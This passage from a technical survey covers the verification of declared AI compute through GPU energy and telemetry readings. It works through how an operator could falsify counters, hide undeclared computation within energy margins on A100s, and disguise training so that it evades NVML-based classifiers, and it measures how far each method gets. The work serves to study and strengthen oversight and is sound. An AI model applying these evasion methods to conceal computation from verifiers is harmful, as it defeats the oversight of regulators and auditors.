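A control room can defend itself by securing some of its meters against tampering. Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, showed that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. Dán and Sandberg (2010), in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, state the condition as protecting q meters whose rows of H have rank q, which means the protected readings must determine every unknown on their own. Any change that raises no alarm has to leave the protected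 readings as they are, and if those readings determine the whole state, only c = 0 does that.

In the five-bus example, the four line meters form a chain from bus 1 through buses 2, 4 and 5 to bus 3, so protecting them protects every angle. But if the control room protects the meter for power entering at bus 4 instead of the last line meter in the chain, the attack on bus 3 still works, because the bus 4 reading can be calculated from two of the protected line meters.

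Fully protecting the 300-bus grid would take 299 secure meters. Bi and Zhang give a weaker condition for a control room that is concerned with only some of the unknowns. The protected readings then only have to determine those unknowns. For a single unknown, this means that deleting its column from the protected rows of H lowers their rank by one. In the five-bus grid, one secure meter on the line between buses 1 and 2 is enough to protect the angle at bus 2.

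How hard an attack is also depends on how the readings travel. Dán and Sandberg consider an attacker who takes over the communication unit at a substation and can then change every reading that passes through it. Adding meters to that substation does not make the attack harder. Similarly, if all the counters on a chip reach the verifier through one driver, an attacker who controls that driver can change every counter reading, and adding counters does not make this harder.

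In *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) call perfect protection of meters a very strong assumption. They treat each meter's security as dependent on how much the defender spends on it.

### A chip with three counters

Suppose a verifier receives three totals from a chip: operations N, memory bytes B and energy E. For the moment, suppose also that the verifier knows the coefficients in the energy equation and that the chip exchanges no data with other chips. The unknowns are the true N and the true B, and H has three rows:

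| Reading | Coefficient of N | Coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|
| Operation counter | 1 | 0 |
| Byte counter | 0 | 1 |
| Energy, less overhead | r | m |

As before, r is the energy per operation and m is the energy per memory byte. With three readings and two unknowns, the verifier has one extra reading to use as a check.

An operator who can alter all three readings can falsify them without failing the check. The operator picks any change ΔN in the operations and any change ΔB in the bytes, then changes the energy by rΔN + mΔB. The simplest method is to scale down the operations, the bytes and the energy above overhead by the same factor, but the operator could also cut the operations by 60% and the bytes by 10%.

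By the condition that Dán and Sandberg state, the verifier needs two protected readings, and any two of the three will do. Protecting N alone takes either a secure operation counter, or a secure byte counter and a secure energy meter together. In the second case the verifier can ignore the reported operations and calculate the true figure:

N = (E − P0·T − mB)/r

A secure energy meter alone is not enough, because one reading cannot determine two unknowns. The operator can still alter both the operation count N and the memory traffic B, but only if rΔN + mΔB = 0. To declare fewer operations, the operator has to declare more memory traffic to account for the energy.

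### Trading operations for bytes

The number of operations an operator can hide by overstating memory traffic depends on how much energy a byte takes relative to an operation. *TokenJoule* (2026), an energy model for language-model training and inference, assigns 0.70 picojoules (pJ) to an fp16 matrix operation on the A100 and 104.88 pJ to a byte of main-memory traffic. At those rates, each extra byte the operator claims accounts for the energy of about 150 missing operations.

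These figures fit the earlier example, in which an A100 draws an average of 320 watts over a day of training. Arithmetic would take 140 watts and memory 105. The remaining 75 watts are within the range Kimpson and colleagues measured for overhead.

The operator can claim another 1,039 GB per second before the reported traffic reaches the bandwidth ceiling. That is enough to hide 156 trillion operations per second.

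| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 200 trillion | 44 trillion |
| Memory traffic per second | 1,000 GB | 2,039 GB |
| Power for arithmetic | 140 W | 31 W |
| Power for memory | 105 W | 214 W |
| Overhead | 75 W | 75 W |
| Total, from the protected meter | 320 W | 320 W |

The operator has hidden 78% of the work without tampering with the energy meter. If every chip in a cluster reported this way, a run of 4.5×10^25 operations would appear to be just under 10^25. A verifier might doubt that a chip ran its memory at the data sheet's full speed all day, but a claim of 1,800 GB per second would still hide 60% of the work. The operator can hide even more when a program has little memory traffic. If the chip had really moved less than about 700 GB per second, the operator could have reported that it did no arithmetic.

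The false report implies 7.2 pJ per operation, more than three times the fp16 maximum of 2.19 pJ. But Kimpson and colleagues measured that maximum on a matrix multiplication with a lot of arithmetic per byte, and they expect the energy per operation to change substantially in programs limited by memory speed. The operator would claim to have run such a program. The reported ratio of 22 operations per byte is roughly that of a chip generating text for 22 users at once, because the chip would read each two-byte parameter once and perform two operations with it for each user.

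The size of the trade depends heavily on m, and published figures differ. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) lists 250–450 pJ for a memory access of this type, or 31–56 pJ per byte if each access moves 64 bits. *RPU* (2026), a design for an inference chip, implies about 28 pJ per byte for a newer generation of the memory. Suppose the chip still draws 320 watts, with 75 watts of overhead and the rest used by memory and arithmetic. The operator could then hide 13% of the operations at 28 pJ per byte, 15–31% at 31–56 pJ per byte, and 78% at *TokenJoule*'s figure.

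An operator can also overstate the work by reporting more operations and less memory traffic. Raising the reported rate from 200 trillion operations per second to the peak of 312 trillion requires reporting about 750 GB per second less traffic. That leaves 250 GB per second, well above the minimum of about 92 that large matrix multiplications need at that speed. If the operator can change the byte count, the protected energy meter therefore doesn't limit overstatement any further than the data sheet's peak rate already does.

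### What another counter adds

In grid terms, the number of independent checks is the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, so a new counter adds a check only if it adds no new unknown. A count of issuing cycles adds a check, but a counter that ticks whenever any part of the chip is busy does not, because how much of the chip was busy is a new unknown.

Traffic between chips in a cluster uses energy, so it is an unknown in the energy equation whether or not anybody counts it. A link counter removes that unknown only if the verifier also knows the energy per link byte, which *TokenJoule* sets at 64 pJ.

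An extra check makes the report more secure only if the operator cannot alter the new reading along with the others. A modified driver can falsify the count of issuing cycles as easily as the count of operations, but a secure cycle counter is enough to protect N. A secure energy reading may be easier to obtain because a meter outside the chip can supply it, but the verifier would also need a secure byte counter.

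### Where the analogy weakens

This assumes that the verifier knows r and m as well as grid operators know their lines. A grid's coefficients come from its layout and the properties of its lines, regardless of how much power is being used, but a chip's coefficients depend on the work it is doing. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, numeric format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5.

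The energy per memory byte is no more certain. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, a 2026 study of real memory chips, notes that measurements of this kind of memory are scarce. It also describes data and access patterns designed to draw more power than the industry's standard test.

If the verifier knows nothing about r, the three-counter chip has three unknowns and three readings. With no surplus reading, the operator can explain any report by choosing a suitable r. In practice the verifier knows a range for r, so the check still works, but it only catches a report that implies an r outside that range.

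Random meter noise averages out if the verifier watches for long enough, but uncertainty about r remains because the operator chooses the format, the data and the clock speed, and can keep r at whichever end of the range is more useful. The operator also knows the coefficients better than the verifier does, whereas someone attacking a grid has to find out coefficients that the control room already knows.

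A verifier who knows which program ran can detect false reports more easily. *TokenJoule* predicts memory traffic and matrix operations from a description of the model and the hardware. Its predictions differed from the hardware counters by an average of 3.3% over 99 training and inference runs on A100s, and by 6.6% over 52 runs on the newer H100. A prediction that accurate would expose the false report above, because the declared program would need about 200 operations per byte and the report shows 22. To avoid detection, the operator would also have to declare a program that does perform 22 operations per byte.

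## Energy against declared operations on an Nvidia A100

A verifier who can trust only the energy meter knows how many joules a chip used but not how many operations it performed, and the operator has much control over the energy each operation uses. In the false reports discussed so far, the operator ran the chip normally and changed the numbers afterward. Here the operator plans ahead, runs the declared job in whatever way uses the least energy, and puts the energy saved toward a second, undeclared job. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much computation an operator could hide this way on an A100.

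The paper's measure of this is β, the largest hidden computation that the energy reading cannot rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity. Capacity is the number of operations the chip could execute in the same period at its peak rate in the declared format. For an A100 declared to be working in fp16, it is 312 trillion operations per second, or 2.70×10^19 per day. The paper's worst case is β = 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the hidden job may use int8, which this chip multiplies twice as fast as fp16.

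The calculation assumes that the energy reading is correct and that the declared work ran in the declared format. Hidden work can only add to the energy used, so the verifier raises an alarm only when the total is more than the declared work could have used.

### Why energy per operation is a range

Kimpson and colleagues divide the variation in energy per operation among four factors. The width of a factor is the ratio between the highest and lowest energy per operation across its settings.

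| Factor | Width | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric format | 13.5× | Measured |
| Operand values (the numbers being multiplied) | 1.88× | Measured |
| Data locality (how far the data has to travel) | 1.04× | Measured, for one program |
| Supply voltage, which rises with clock speed | About 1.5× | Assumed |

To measure the widths, the researchers ran the same 2,048 × 2,048 matrix multiplication in 60 versions, covering five formats, six kinds of data and two ways of placing the data in memory. The size of the matrices fixes the operation count at about 17 billion, so the experiment needed no operation counter. The chip repeated each version for about 1.5 seconds, and the researchers divided the energy by the number of operations. To find the width of one factor, they held the other two constant and took the typical ratio between the highest and lowest energy per operation.

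Int8 multiplication of zeros used the least energy, 0.786 picojoules (pJ) per operation, and an fp32 version used the most, 19.5 pJ. The 24.8-fold span is close to the 26.5 obtained by multiplying the three factors' measured widths, so the factors act almost independently. Most of the span comes from the number format. A verifier who has confirmed that the declared work ran in fp16 can ignore the other formats and use the fp16 range given earlier, 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

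Operand values account for nearly all of that remaining factor of two. The test data ranged from zeros to a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns, designed to flip every input bit at each step. Random numbers used about as much energy as the checkerboard. An honest training job's data probably resembles random numbers more than zeros, so its energy use should be near the top of the range. The calculation of β still allows for the declared job using energy at the bottom of the range, which favours the operator.

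Other researchers have found effects of similar size. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied large 64-bit matrices on A100s in a supercomputer. The chip drew about 398 watts on random values and 239 watts on matrices filled with a single value. Because the random case also ran about 4% slower, its energy per operation was 1.74 times as high. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites later A100 tests in which the choice of data changed power by nearly 40%.

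The small width for locality is specific to this program. A large matrix multiplication performs many operations on each byte it fetches, so fetching adds little to its total energy use. In *EnergAIzer*, which presents a power model for GPUs, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) compared two matrix multiplications that took about the same time. One drew 197 watts and the other 236 because they reused different amounts of cached data. The fp16 range does not cover programs limited by memory speed, so an operator who declares such a program may have more room to hide work than β suggests.

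The voltage figure is an estimate. The researchers could not set the clock on the computing cluster, and the chip's control software kept it between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz throughout. They assumed that the supply voltage can vary by about 10% either way. Energy per operation scales with the square of the voltage, so this range changes it by a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. *GreenLLM* (2025) offers some support for the idea that slowing the clock saves energy. In its tests of a language model on an A100, energy use was lowest at around 950 to 1,050 MHz, well below the 1,410 MHz maximum. Those totals include overhead, so they don't confirm the factor of 1.5.

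### Idle power and the price of a hidden operation

An operator can also save energy on overhead. The range used earlier, 59.8 to 101 watts, comes from 25 readings of an idle A100 in five states. The readings ran from 62.9 watts, before any program had started, to 96.2 watts, just after a heavy job. Allowing 5% at each end for meter error makes the range 41.2 watts wide.

The chip stayed at the top of this range only briefly, as its draw fell from 96.2 to 76.5 watts over five successive readings. The paper keeps the peak because an operator could put the chip in that state and the meter would not show it. Using the median for each state would narrow the range to 23.9 watts but lower the headline β only from 1.16 to about 1.11.

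The last input is the energy that one extra hidden operation adds. Dividing total energy by total operations overstates it, because the chip would have drawn idle power anyway. The researchers instead fixed a window of 10 seconds. The chip spent 30% of it on a declared fp16 job, then ran some number of hidden multiplications, and idled for the rest. Suppose one hidden multiplication uses e joules, takes t seconds and contains c operations. It replaces t seconds of idling at power P, so each hidden operation adds

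(e − P·t)/c joules

The researchers varied the hidden work from nothing to 48% of the window, always multiplying zeros because that uses the least energy. Total energy rose almost perfectly linearly, by 0.53 pJ per int8 operation and 0.77 pJ per fp16 operation. Simply dividing energy by the number of operations would have given about 0.79 pJ for int8. The paper uses the lower 95% confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, because a lower energy per hidden operation gives a higher β.

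### Two caps on hidden work

Let N_d be the declared operations and N_h the hidden ones. The chip's energy over a window of T seconds is

E = r_d·N_d + r_h·N_h + P0·T

where r_d and r_h are the energy per declared and per hidden operation, and P0 is the overhead power. This is the earlier energy equation with the cost of data movement folded into the two rates.

An honest run could use as much as r_max·N_d + P_max·T, where "max" marks the top of each measured range. The verifier has to accept any total up to that. The operator does best by running the declared work at r_min and the overhead at P_min, which leaves

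(r_max − r_min)·N_d + (P_max − P_min)·T

joules for hidden work. Dividing this by r_h gives the largest number of hidden operations that the energy allows. The double counting of overhead noted earlier almost cancels here, because the calculation uses only the difference between two rates measured at nearly the same speed.

To express the result as a share of capacity, divide by F·T, where F is the chip's peak rate in the declared format. Let h be the declared utilisation, N_d/(F·T). Then

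energy cap = s·h + b

where

s = (r_max − r_min)/r_h

b = (P_max − P_min)/(r_h·F)

The slope s is how much work can be hidden per declared operation, and the intercept b is how much can be hidden even when the chip is declared idle, because its overhead is uncertain.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the window, which leaves 1 − h. If the chip runs the hidden format γ times as fast as the declared one,

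capacity cap = γ·(1 − h)

β at a given utilisation is the smaller of the two caps. The energy cap rises with h, because more declared work provides more cover. The capacity cap falls, because more declared work leaves less free time. The worst case is where they meet:

h* = (γ − b)/(s + γ)

β* = γ·(s + b)/(s + γ)

### Where 1.16 comes from

With fp16 declared and int8 hidden, the inputs are

s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 = 2.14

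b = 41.2/(0.51 × 312) = 0.26

γ = 624/312 = 2

In the second line, a picojoule multiplied by a trillion operations per second is one watt, so the units cancel. The worst case is therefore

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) = 1.16

at a declared utilisation of 42%.

Over a day, the operator declares 1.13×10^19 operations, which take about 10 hours at peak speed. Running them at the bottom of the fp16 energy range instead of the top saves 12.4 MJ, and keeping the overhead low saves another 3.6 MJ. The 15.9 MJ total is enough for 3.1×10^19 hidden int8 operations at 0.51 pJ each, which exactly fill the remaining 14 hours at peak speed. The chip then does 2.75 hidden operations for every declared one.

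| Declared utilisation | Energy cap | Capacity cap | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

Below a declared utilisation of 42%, the energy reading limits how much work an operator can hide. Above 42%, the limit is the chip's remaining time, and the energy reading gives no tighter limit than the chip's published peak rate. An operator could declare 42% without arousing suspicion, since Erben and colleagues put the utilisation of language-model training runs between 20% and 60%.

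The capacity cap is high because it uses published peak speeds. The researchers' programs reached 246.9 trillion operations per second in fp16 and 307.7 trillion in int8, so int8 was 1.25 times as fast as fp16, rather than twice as fast as the published peaks imply. With the measured speeds, β would be 0.91, as a fraction of a smaller capacity.

The hidden work in this calculation is also useless, because it only multiplies zeros in int8. Kimpson and colleagues argue that anyone secretly training a frontier model would almost certainly use fp16 or the similar bf16. If the verifier can assume fp16, each hidden operation uses at least 0.76 pJ and runs no faster than a declared one, so β falls to 0.66. That assumption would be harder to defend on newer chips that also multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers quickly.

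### How much the researchers managed to hide

The formula assumes that the operator can combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, which may not be possible in any real program. To see how much of the 1.16 was attainable, the researchers built pairs of runs on another A100. Each pair had an honest run and a dishonest run that did the same declared work plus some hidden work, arranged so that both used nearly the same energy. The dishonest runs passed the verifier's test while hiding up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

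At the most successful run's declared utilisation of 21.6%, the formula allows 0.72. The runs reached none of the extremes that the formula combines. Each hidden operation used 0.54 pJ instead of 0.51, and the honest run's declared work used 1.84 pJ per operation instead of 2.19, which left less energy for hidden work. The programs also ran below peak speed, and above a declared utilisation of about 24% they no longer fitted into the window. So for this chip and fp16 declared work, the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is serious, because it means nearly two hidden operations for every declared one.

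### What more knowledge is worth

Kimpson and colleagues then work out how far β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row below includes the knowledge and assumptions from the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Input that changes | β | Most hidden operations in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in fp16 | Starting point | 1.16 | 3.1×10^19 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed and locality | Width of declared range: 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 9.2×10^18 |
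| Hidden work resembles measured transformer blocks | Cost of hidden work: 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 1.9×10^18 |
| The chip was never in its cold idle state | Width of overhead range: 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | 1.6×10^18 |

In re-execution, the verifier runs the declared work again on its own hardware with the data the operator used, so it can measure the energy cost directly instead of allowing for the whole fp16 range. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical. On three more A100s, the limits of the measured ranges agreed to within 2–3%, or about 0.02 to 0.04 pJ. The paper assumes a gap of 0.05 pJ between chips. If the gap were 0.2 pJ, β would be 0.54. After re-execution, most of the remaining β comes from overhead, because the intercept b is still 0.26.

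The third row is for more realistic work than multiplying zeros. The researchers took one of the stacked transformer blocks that make up Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, converted it to int8 and fed it real text. They added varying amounts of this work to a fixed window, as they had with the zeros, and tested two shapes of the block. The marginal energy was 2.54 pJ per operation for one shape and 3.21 pJ for the other, about five or six times the energy of multiplying zeros. The table gives 2.53 pJ, the lower confidence limit for the shape that used less energy.

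This step is an assumption about the operator, because the verifier cannot tell from the energy meter what the hidden work was. The researchers do not claim that all useful computation uses at least 2.53 pJ. Even without re-execution, the assumption would bring the formula's β down to 0.40, almost as low as re-execution achieves on its own. Much of the drop from 1.16 to 0.059 therefore depends on what the verifier assumes about hidden work.

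The last row excludes the lowest idle readings because a chip that is busy throughout the window cannot be cold. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the final β of 0.059. A trusted on-site measurement of the overhead would leave only the meter's error and reduce β to 0.030.

### Why the verifier needs to see the clock

β drops from 1.16 to 0.34 only if the verifier reruns the work at the clock speed the operator used. Clock speed determines the voltage, and the energy meter measures neither. A verifier who doesn't know the clock speed may rerun the declared work at a different voltage from the operator's, which can change the energy per operation by a factor of up to 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues find that β then stays at about 1.

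A rough calculation gives the same result. Suppose the declared work costs 2.19 pJ per operation at the highest voltage. At the lowest it would cost 2.19/1.5 = 1.46 pJ. The verifier has to allow for the difference of 0.73 pJ, and the formula then gives

s = 0.73/0.51 = 1.43

β* = 2 × (1.43 + 0.26)/(1.43 + 2) = 0.99

Re-execution therefore needs a trusted clock reading to achieve much. With one, it removes about 70% of the hidden computation allowed by the headline figure. This is the paper's clearest numerical case for a second trusted counter, but it depends on the assumed factor of 1.5. A smaller voltage range would make the clock reading less valuable.

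The paper gives no β for a verifier who sees the clock but does not re-execute the work. Nobody has a deployable way to obtain the clock reading, and the researchers did not measure the voltage range. Using 1.16 for an unknown clock is also a problem, because the fp16 range comes from a chip whose clock stayed near its maximum. That makes 1.16 closer to a figure for a known clock speed.

An operator free to slow the chip could do better. If lower voltage cut the energy of every operation by a factor of 1.5, the declared work could use as little as 0.73 pJ per operation and the hidden work 0.34 pJ. The formula would then give about 1.5, although a slower chip would also have less capacity for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the clock widens the declared range and may reduce the energy that hidden work needs.

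A count of clock ticks would supply the missing reading, because dividing it by the length of the window gives the average clock speed. The verifier would need readings at short intervals, since an average can hide a mixture of fast and slow periods. A tick counter records less than the issuing-cycle counter described earlier, which would determine the operation count without any energy reading. But the clock may be easier to observe from outside. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, or that the facility could lock the clocks at a set speed.

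Measurements on a newer chip also suggest that knowing the clock speed helps predict energy use. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, predicted the energy that matrix programs use on Nvidia's B200. Assuming a fixed energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9% and a largest error of 25%. Counting different kinds of operation and data movement separately cut the average to 2.3%, and adding the measured relation between clock speed and voltage cut it to 0.95%. The tests involved no attempt at deception, and the chips ran within a narrow band of clock speeds, so clock speed accounted for less of the variation in energy than it would with a dishonest operator.

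The same tests show that clock speed does not always determine voltage. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, switches between two voltage curves depending on its temperature. On such a chip, the verifier would need to know the temperature too.

### Conditions on the result

All of Kimpson and colleagues' figures come from a single GPU model, driver version and cluster. The formula applies to any chip, but its inputs would have to be measured again for each new one.

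The researchers also had no external meter, so they read energy from a counter on the chip. An operator could falsify that counter, which doesn't matter in a laboratory calibration, but the counter may also be inaccurate. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), which covers more than 70 GPUs, reports that the A100's built-in power sensor samples only 25% of the running time. Nvidia does not say whether the energy counter has the same gaps, or how accurate it is on this chip. The 5% allowance comes from Nvidia's documentation for much older GPUs. An external meter would avoid these problems but would also measure losses in power conversion and cooling, which widen the overhead range and raise β.

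The assumption that the declared work ran is harder to satisfy. If the operator only pretended to run it, the whole window would be free for hidden work, and the capacity cap would rise from 2 × (1 − h) to 2. Re-execution shows how much energy the declared work would have used, but the verifier still needs evidence that the operator's chip performed it.

The calculation also uses only total energy, although changes in power over time can indicate what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows this with external current meters, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows it with facility meters.

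The paper gives no bound for a whole data centre. If every chip had its own trusted meter and declaration, the verifier could add up the single-chip limits. For the earlier example of 5,800 A100s running for 100 days, the total would be 1.8×10^25 hidden operations at a β of 1.16, above the EU threshold of 10^25. It would be 5.3×10^24 at a β of 0.34 and 9.2×10^23 at a β of 0.059. With a single meter for the whole building, the operator could also choose how to spread the declared work among chips and formats, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how much more that would let it hide.

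## Do more signals help? Two experiments with built-in GPU readings

The A100 limits account for an operator who exploits every uncertainty in a single energy reading. Two other experiments from 2026 gave the verifier several readings that Nvidia GPUs already report. One estimated how many operations a training job performed, and the other tried to distinguish training from other work. Both also tested jobs designed to mislead the verifier.

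### Estimating operations on two V100s

The first experiment used two Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre GPU, connected by NVLink. The estimator could not see the training code. It had three readings: the power each GPU drew, the share of time its memory interface was active, and the bytes it exchanged with the other GPU. It combined them in the energy equation, solved for the number of operations:

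N = (E − mB − lL − P·t)/r

E is now the energy above the GPUs' idle draw, t is the length of the job, and P is the overhead of running any job. The other symbols mean the same as before. The researcher fitted r, m, l and P to jobs with known operation counts.

The memory-byte total B was only a rough estimate because the GPUs reported how often the memory interface was active, not how much data it moved. The researcher multiplied the active time by the maximum bandwidth of 900 GB per second, so an interface that was active half the time counted as moving 450 GB per second, regardless of the actual amount.

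The jobs trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, on random tokens in fp16. Each of the two GPUs held a full copy of the model, and they averaged their updates over NVLink after every step. The researcher tried 91 combinations of model width, depth, sequence length, batch size and other settings, kept the 88 in which both GPUs were busy at least 80% of the time, and ran each ten times. The true operation count came from the matrix sizes.

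The researcher fitted the constants on a random two thirds of the workloads, tested the estimator on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
| Power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

The extra readings made the linear estimator worse. This can happen when the inputs rise and fall together, because it is then hard to tell from the data how much energy to attribute to each. The fitted constants may suit the 59 or so calibration workloads but fail on new ones.

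The researcher welcomed the result because it suggests that a verifier may need only power meters. But the neural network, which did best, used all three readings, plus the job's duration and several ratios between them. The experiment did not test a neural network on power alone, so the improvement may have come from the extra readings, the more flexible model, or both.

An earlier version of the experiment ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an Nvidia GPU. The linear estimator, using power and memory activity, had a mean error of 4.5% over 21 workloads, all in fp32. But in 59% of the random splits, it was off by more than 10% on at least one of the seven test workloads. This mean error isn't directly comparable to the median error reported for the larger machine, but the approach was clearly less accurate there. Both machines are far smaller than a cluster that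 trains frontier models.

### Why the extra readings added so little

NVLink traffic could hardly have helped, because the estimator used it only to subtract the energy of moving data between the GPUs. Each V100 can send about 150 GB per second over NVLink. At *TokenJoule*'s 64 pJ per link byte, sending at that rate takes about 10 of the 300 watts the GPU can draw. Most jobs would use much less, since the two GPUs exchange updates only once per training step.

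Memory traffic uses more energy, so it is less obvious why that reading didn't help. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, provide a likely explanation. They ran almost 3,000 training jobs on six GPU models and compared power with the share of the chip's peak speed that the training algorithm used. A single straight line for each GPU model predicted power with an average error of 3.5% to 13.7%. When they fitted a separate line for each combination of numeric format and batch size, the error fell to about 1%, close to the difference between repeated runs of the same job. Adding another sensor would therefore have improved the predictions very little for jobs limited by arithmetic speed.

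All the V100 jobs used fp16, but their batch sizes ranged from 2 to 32 sequences per GPU. Adding batch size to the linear estimator may therefore have helped more than another energy correction. A verifier would normally get the batch size from the operator's declaration, so the verifier would need to check that too.

Enskat and Wiesner also had an easier task than a verifier, because they predicted power from arithmetic. A verifier has to estimate arithmetic from power, which magnifies the error. On their A100, each additional percentage point of peak speed added 4.49 watts. Jobs with a batch of 128 drew 307 watts on average, so the average error of 11% is about 34 watts, or 7.5 percentage points of peak speed. Those jobs ran at 28% of peak speed, so the operation count would be wrong by about a quarter. Kimpson and colleagues point out that most published power models predict power from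 known work and come from tests with cooperative users, while a verifier has to do the reverse with an operator who may be trying to evade the sensor.

Estimating arithmetic from power fails badly when memory speed limits the job. Enskat and Wiesner's A100 jobs averaged 0.4% of peak speed and 189 watts with one sequence per batch, and 28.1% and 307 watts with 128 sequences. The larger batches did 70 times the arithmetic per second for 1.6 times the power. An estimator calibrated on them would greatly overestimate the arithmetic in the small ones. Enskat and Wiesner conclude that such jobs need a memory reading as well.

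The V100 experiment mostly avoided this problem by requiring jobs to keep the GPU at least 80% busy. Enskat and Wiesner's single-sequence jobs kept the GPUs only about 40–55% busy on most models. The 80% requirement is reasonable for honest frontier training, because developers want to use expensive chips fully. But it also means the finding about power alone applies to the kind of work where a memory reading matters least. An operator who blames a high energy reading on memory traffic would be claiming to have run the kind of job the experiment excluded.

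### Unusual workloads on the V100s

The researcher next played the dishonest operator, who could change the job but not the readings. The disguised job could use at most twice the GPU time of an ordinary one. The researcher tried three broad kinds of disguise: interrupting the job, choosing unusual training settings, and limiting the GPUs' power. The estimators kept the constants they had learned from ordinary jobs.

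Under the most effective strategy, the median error rose to about 25%. The worst case was a 41% underestimate, which would make a run of 1.69×10^25 operations look like one just below 10^25. Unusual settings had the largest effect, while limiting the power had no effect distinguishable from the estimator's ordinary error. Interruptions could cause errors in the program that detected where one job ended and the next began, but they would matter less to a verifier who adds up all the work on a chip.

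The neural network was the most accurate estimator on ordinary jobs but the easiest to mislead, with its error increasing by as much as 36%. A flexible model can fit its calibration data closely without learning relationships that hold for other data. The linear equation fits less well, but its form comes from how chips use energy, which limits how erratic its estimates can be on unfamiliar work.

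These results may overstate the danger, because the researcher didn't check whether a model trained with the unusual settings would be any good. The researcher also acted as both attacker and defender, so the attacker knew the estimator better than a real operator might. But the tests left out the factors that Kimpson and colleagues found most important. Every job used fp16, and none used data chosen to lower the energy per operation. The 41% is therefore the largest error in a small set of trials, and an operator with more freedom could probably cause a larger one.

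A long training run would not average the error away, because it repeats nearly the same step for months. If the estimate is 25% too low for that combination of settings on the first day, it will probably still be about 25% too low at the end.

### Telling training from other work

A compute report can give an accurate operation count but mislabel the workload. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether built-in GPU readings can expose false labels. Once a second, they took nine readings from NVML, none of which counts operations: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer.

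The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The remaining 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. In 421 of the training runs, they had disguised the work as something else.

The classifier was a random forest, which lets several hundred decision trees vote. It divided each recording into windows of 30 seconds and reduced each window to 166 numbers. Most of these describe one reading at a time, such as its average, its spread or how regularly it repeats. As the disguises became harder to detect, the researchers added features based on physical effects that they expected an operator to find difficult to hide:

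- **Power–memory correlation** measures whether power and memory rise and fall together. A disguise that makes one of them look normal may leave the relation between the two looking wrong.
- **Cumulative energy** adds up power over time, so moving work from one moment to another does not remove it from the total.
- **Memory plateau** features measure how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to level off.

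Only the first of these compares two different readings. The other two follow one reading over time.

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from held-out runs. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. In a data centre with 10,000 chips doing only inference, it would flag about 300 of them at any moment. A verifier could wait for repeated alarms from the same chip, but that would not help if the classifier consistently mislabelled an honestly reported program as training.

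Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% on the same data. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the difference to combinations of features that the simpler method cannot use. As on the V100s, a flexible model performed better than a linear one. The paper doesn't compare nine readings with power alone, so it also doesn't show how much the other eight contributed.

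The patterns carried over well between chips. When the researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%. Estimating operations carries over less well, because it requires refitting the relation between power and arithmetic for every GPU model.

A simpler test based on arithmetic intensity (operations per byte of memory traffic) would not have distinguished training from inference, even with exact counts of both operations and bytes. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 variants on an H100, nearly all of them inference and none of them full training. Of these, 101 (35%) had as many operations per byte as training does. Inference can reach that level when it runs on a large batch, for example.

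### Detecting disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds, ending with 20 families of disguise. To simulate an attack the verifier has never seen, they trained the classifier on all the families but one and tested it on that one.

| Class of disguise | Detected after training on honest work only | Detected after training on other disguises too |
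|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the GPU appears | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating other kinds of work | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Presenting training as inference | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several of these | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designing the disguise with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

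Good results with cooperative users may not hold against disguises, since one disguise in the first column escaped detection completely. Training on other disguises helped a great deal, raising average detection of an unseen family to 95%, or 92% with the last row included. The result for several GPUs matters most for frontier training, which needs many chips, but the largest machine tested had only eight GPUs.

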